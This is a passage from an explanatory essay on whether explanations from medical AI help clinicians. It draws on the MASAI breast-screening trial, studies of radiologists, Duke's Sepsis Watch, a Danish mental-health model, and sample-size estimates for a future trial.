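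The mole experiment shows why researchers need to measure people's decisions separately from their opinions of the explanations. A person can want an explanation, find it convincing and be less accurate because of it. A list containing the word "left" is hardly a satisfying explanation, yet people gave better answers after seeing lists like it. A company that chose explanations by asking users which they liked would probably choose fluent reasons over clumsy word lists, and might remove signs that could have warned people of a mistake.

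None of these experiments and surveys measured anyone's health. The participants judged photographs, sentences and imaginary systems, and their answers affected no patient's treatment. Even the task with moles was artificial, as Xu and colleagues admit, because people at home have to decide whether to show a mole to somebody, not whether to label it "melanoma" or "harmless mole". To find out whether explanations help with that decision, researchers would need to give an app to people worried about their own skin, with explanations for only some of them, and record how soon those with melanoma saw a doctor and how many of the others had a harmless mole removed.

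## What happens when hospitals use opaque and explained systems

In the mole experiment, half of the photographs showed melanomas, and the participants had no other work to do. In Swedish breast screening, by contrast, two radiologists reading without AI find cancer in about five of every 1,000 women, and each may get through 50 examinations an hour. Field studies can show whether software helps under such conditions, how clinicians fit it into their work and, in a few cases, what happens to patients afterwards.

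### A trial with more than 105,000 women

The strongest field evidence for an opaque system comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which radiologists used Transpara, a commercial deep-learning system.

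Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists were told to recall the women in this group for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The first five rows below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last three from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

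| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The interval-cancer rate was the trial's main outcome, and the researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise it by more than 20%. The trial met that goal, as the rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). This rules out a large increase but does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

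The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful reading. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the two sensitivities are:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

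Random assignment should give both groups roughly the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. Some of these are probably cancers that standard screening would have found a round later, when they were larger. Others may be cancers that would never have harmed the woman, so finding them exposed her to unnecessary treatment. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. But the AI group also had 21 more invasive cancers of types with a poorer outlook, and it did not have more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts than the other group. Later screening rounds should clarify how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

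This is close to the evidence that London asked for. The researchers tested one system on one task, compared it with standard care and followed the women for two years. The programme found more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and nobody had to explain individual Transpara scores.

The result may not hold under other conditions, though. The trial used one manufacturer's mammography machines and version 1.7.0 of the software, and its 16 radiologists were mostly experienced. The researchers did not record ethnicity, so they cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups. They are keeping the mammograms to test newer versions of the software. That will show whether a new version's scores are better, but not how radiologists would respond to them.

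### Scores, circles and the radiologists' own judgement

Transpara is a black box, but on examinations scored 8 or higher, it also circled suspicious areas and gave each a number from 1 to 98. Like the rectangles in some other products, the circles don't show what made an area suspicious. The radiologists knew the overall score from the start, but their instructions were to read the images without the circles first and turn the circles on at the end.

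The trial's interim analysis, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, shows how sharply the scores separated the women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Circles available | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
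| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, although most writers on automation bias treat such influence as a danger. Radiologists who know that cancer is very rare in one group of images should recall fewer healthy women from it, and they should look harder at a group they know contains many cancers.

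Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores and circles had not caused harmful automation bias, because false alarms did not increase. But a radiologist can also trust a low score too much and miss a cancer. The later figures on interval cancers are a better check on that mistake, and they are reassuring for the programme as a whole. An overall rate can still hide missed cancers among women with low scores.

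The radiologists often overruled the software. Across the whole trial they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest 1%, although their instructions were to recall all but the obvious false alarms. In the interim analysis, 136 of the 189 women they recalled from this group had cancer. MASAI therefore tested Transpara and radiologists together, and it can't show how well the software would do alone.

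MASAI also can't show what the circles contributed, because the AI group got the sorting, the scores and the circles together, and the other group got none of them. Many of the 76 extra cancers found could be due to the circles, as someone who favours explanations might argue, or to the scores. Hernström and colleagues note that two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found only 4–5% more cancers with AI, compared with 29% in MASAI. They suggest that seeing the scores and circles during the reading may explain the difference, but also point out that the studies used different software.

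They also suggest that the radiologists came to trust Transpara by learning which of the recalled women had cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the gain in detection was not yet statistically significant after the first 80,000 women. The gain was larger by the end, which could be due to growing trust or to chance.

The trial also shows how much a hospital can learn about a system whose code is secret. According to the interim report, Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from more than ten countries, with biopsy results for over 10,000 cancers. Hernström and colleagues say the software and its source code are commercial and cannot be shared. Haibe-Kains and his co-signatories would find that unsatisfactory. However, a Swedish charity and public bodies paid for the trial, so a hospital doesn't have to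 rely on the maker's word for the results.

### Working with a tool that gives no reasons

MASAI's rules determined much of what happened to each mammogram, whatever the radiologist thought of the software. In most hospitals, clinicians are freer to ignore a tool. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is an ethnographic study of how they use that freedom, based on observing radiologists at work in three departments of a major American hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and estimate the age of patients' bones.

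In all three departments, the tools made the radiologists less certain at first. The software often disagreed with a radiologist's own reading and gave no reasons, so she had no obvious way to resolve the disagreement, whereas two human experts can question each other to find out why they disagree.

Only the lung-cancer radiologists regularly combined the software's results with their own judgement. They had developed ways to work through disagreements with the software by relating its results to what they had seen themselves. This took a lot of time, and they were already overstretched. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the software's results or accepted them without much reflection, neither of which is appropriate reliance.

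The study is good evidence that opacity makes doctors' daily work harder and that some doctors can overcome this, but it is weaker evidence for adding explanations. The departments differed in their tasks and tools, so the lung-cancer radiologists may have succeeded because their software's results were easier to check. An explanation might have saved the others time, or they might have ignored it too. Lebovitz and colleagues also studied how the radiologists worked, not whether their final diagnoses were right.

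Duke University Hospital in North Carolina took another approach with Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that looks for sepsis in emergency patients. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe how it works:

1. The system runs each new patient's electronic record through the model.
2. A patient at high risk appears as a card on a dedicated iPad, which a nurse checks regularly.
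3. The nurse phones the emergency doctor responsible for the patient and tells him the risk category.
4. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse follows the case on the iPad until the treatment is complete.

The doctor gets a call from a colleague rather than a list of reasons from the software, and he decides what to do after considering the patient himself.

The team chose not to make interpretability a priority. Doctors have no single agreed definition of sepsis, experts who review the same cases often disagree about who has it, and nobody fully understands how it develops, so Sendak and colleagues ask what would count as an explanation of a sepsis score. They also compare the model to a blood test. A doctor who orders one usually knows its sensitivity and specificity but not how the laboratory's machine produces the result, and relies on regulators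 to make sure the machine works.

The comparison has a weak point, because regulation of medical AI was still immature and the hospital had to produce the assurance itself. It documented the model thoroughly and tested it on its own patients. The record of Epic's sepsis alert shows why local testing matters. The Duke team also worked with front-line staff to define the problem, left the decision to the doctor and set up regular feedback. Sendak (2020), a separate account of the same project, reports that the hospital had to invest heavily in building trust, defining people's roles and training staff. A hospital that does without explanations in this way may not save any effort.

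The first account draws on the two and a half years of the project, 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators, and more than 30 hours of observation. An anthropologist with independent funding did the interviews and observation, but she wrote the paper with the people who built the tool, and they had reason to describe their choices favourably. The paper shows that a hospital can bring an unexplained model into routine care. The team did not test whether doctors would have responded better to a version with explanations.

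### Explanations for psychologists in Denmark

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, studied a model with unusually full explanations. A free online clinic in Denmark offers therapy for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobias, such as a fear of heights. People apply by filling in questionnaires, and psychologists decide whom to interview. The model estimates which of the four treatments suits an applicant.

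The model is near the interpretable end of Rudin's spectrum. It first combines the answers on each questionnaire into a score, much as psychologists do by hand, and then weighs those scores together with facts such as the applicant's background. The screen shows a probability for each treatment as a shape that is narrower the more certain the prediction is. Below that, it lists the facts that counted for and against the prediction.

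Five of the clinic's nine screening psychologists tried the system on four invented applicants while thinking aloud. One applicant, a man with a fear of bridges and heights, had low totals on all his questionnaires, and several of the psychologists didn't know what to make of him. The explanation pointed to a single answer in which he said he had a phobia. They had overlooked it, and once they saw it they could judge its importance for themselves.

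One psychologist trusted the model more with use "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me". But the developers had trained it on the treatments that the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for past applicants, so it was likely to agree with them. If the psychologists shared a blind spot, the model would probably have learned it, and its explanations would still have seemed sensible to them.

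The psychologists would have let the system send clear cases to an interview, but not reject anyone or make a diagnosis. They wanted it to take account of suicide risk and of what applicants had written in their own words, and they wanted evidence that it was accurate. The developers had measured its balanced accuracy at 79%, but the interviewers did not give the psychologists any performance data. Kelly and colleagues therefore show that explanations can lead clinicians to place limited trust in a system before they have seen any test results. The study had five participants, no real applicants and no deliberately wrong predictions, so it can't show that the trust was deserved.

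### A trial that varies only the explanation

No team appears to have published a randomised trial in live care that gave every clinician the same AI advice and varied only the explanation. Most studies of clinicians and AI examine something else or don't measure patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025, of which 86 compared people working with AI to people working without it. Most measured short-term performance on a task. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions measured what happened to patients.

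Fifty-three of the studies included explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, they made the system easier to interpret or diagnoses more accurate. In 22, some of which are also among the 38, the effects depended on the format, and some formats added to mental effort or encouraged overreliance. As in the vignette studies, little can be inferred from the average about any particular kind of explanation.

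In breast screening, the missing trial might show one group of radiologists Transpara's scores and circles and another only the scores. It would have to be very large, because an explanation is likely to change results less than the AI itself does. For two groups of equal size, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the explanation. The figure 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With invented but plausible effects:

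| What the explanation might improve | Without | With | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women in breast screening | 6.4 | 7.04 | About 256,000 |
| Right diagnoses from chest X-rays in an emergency department | 85% | 87% | About 4,700 |
| Errors of the X-ray software that doctors correct, if it is wrong in 10% of cases | 30% | 40% | About 3,500 |

A screening trial would need nearly five times as many women as MASAI to detect a 10% improvement. A trial on a common problem such as suspected pneumonia looks feasible, though the actual sample would have to be larger because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

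The last row matters most to the dispute over explanations and is the hardest to measure. Researchers can't deliberately give doctors wrong advice about real patients, so they would have to wait for the software to make mistakes, then identify them without relying on the software or the treating doctor. Specialists who hadn't seen the software's output could do this by reviewing every patient's later tests and recovery, including those of patients the software had cleared.

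If a trial assigns patients at random, a doctor who sees explanations for half of her patients may learn what the software tends to respond to and use that knowledge for the other half, which would shrink the measured effect. Assigning whole departments avoids this but requires many more departments. MASAI's radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms they would read, and a trial of explanations could do something similar if doctors carried over little from one group to the other. The trial should also run for months, because a doctor who studies every heat map in the first week may have stopped looking at them by the tenth.
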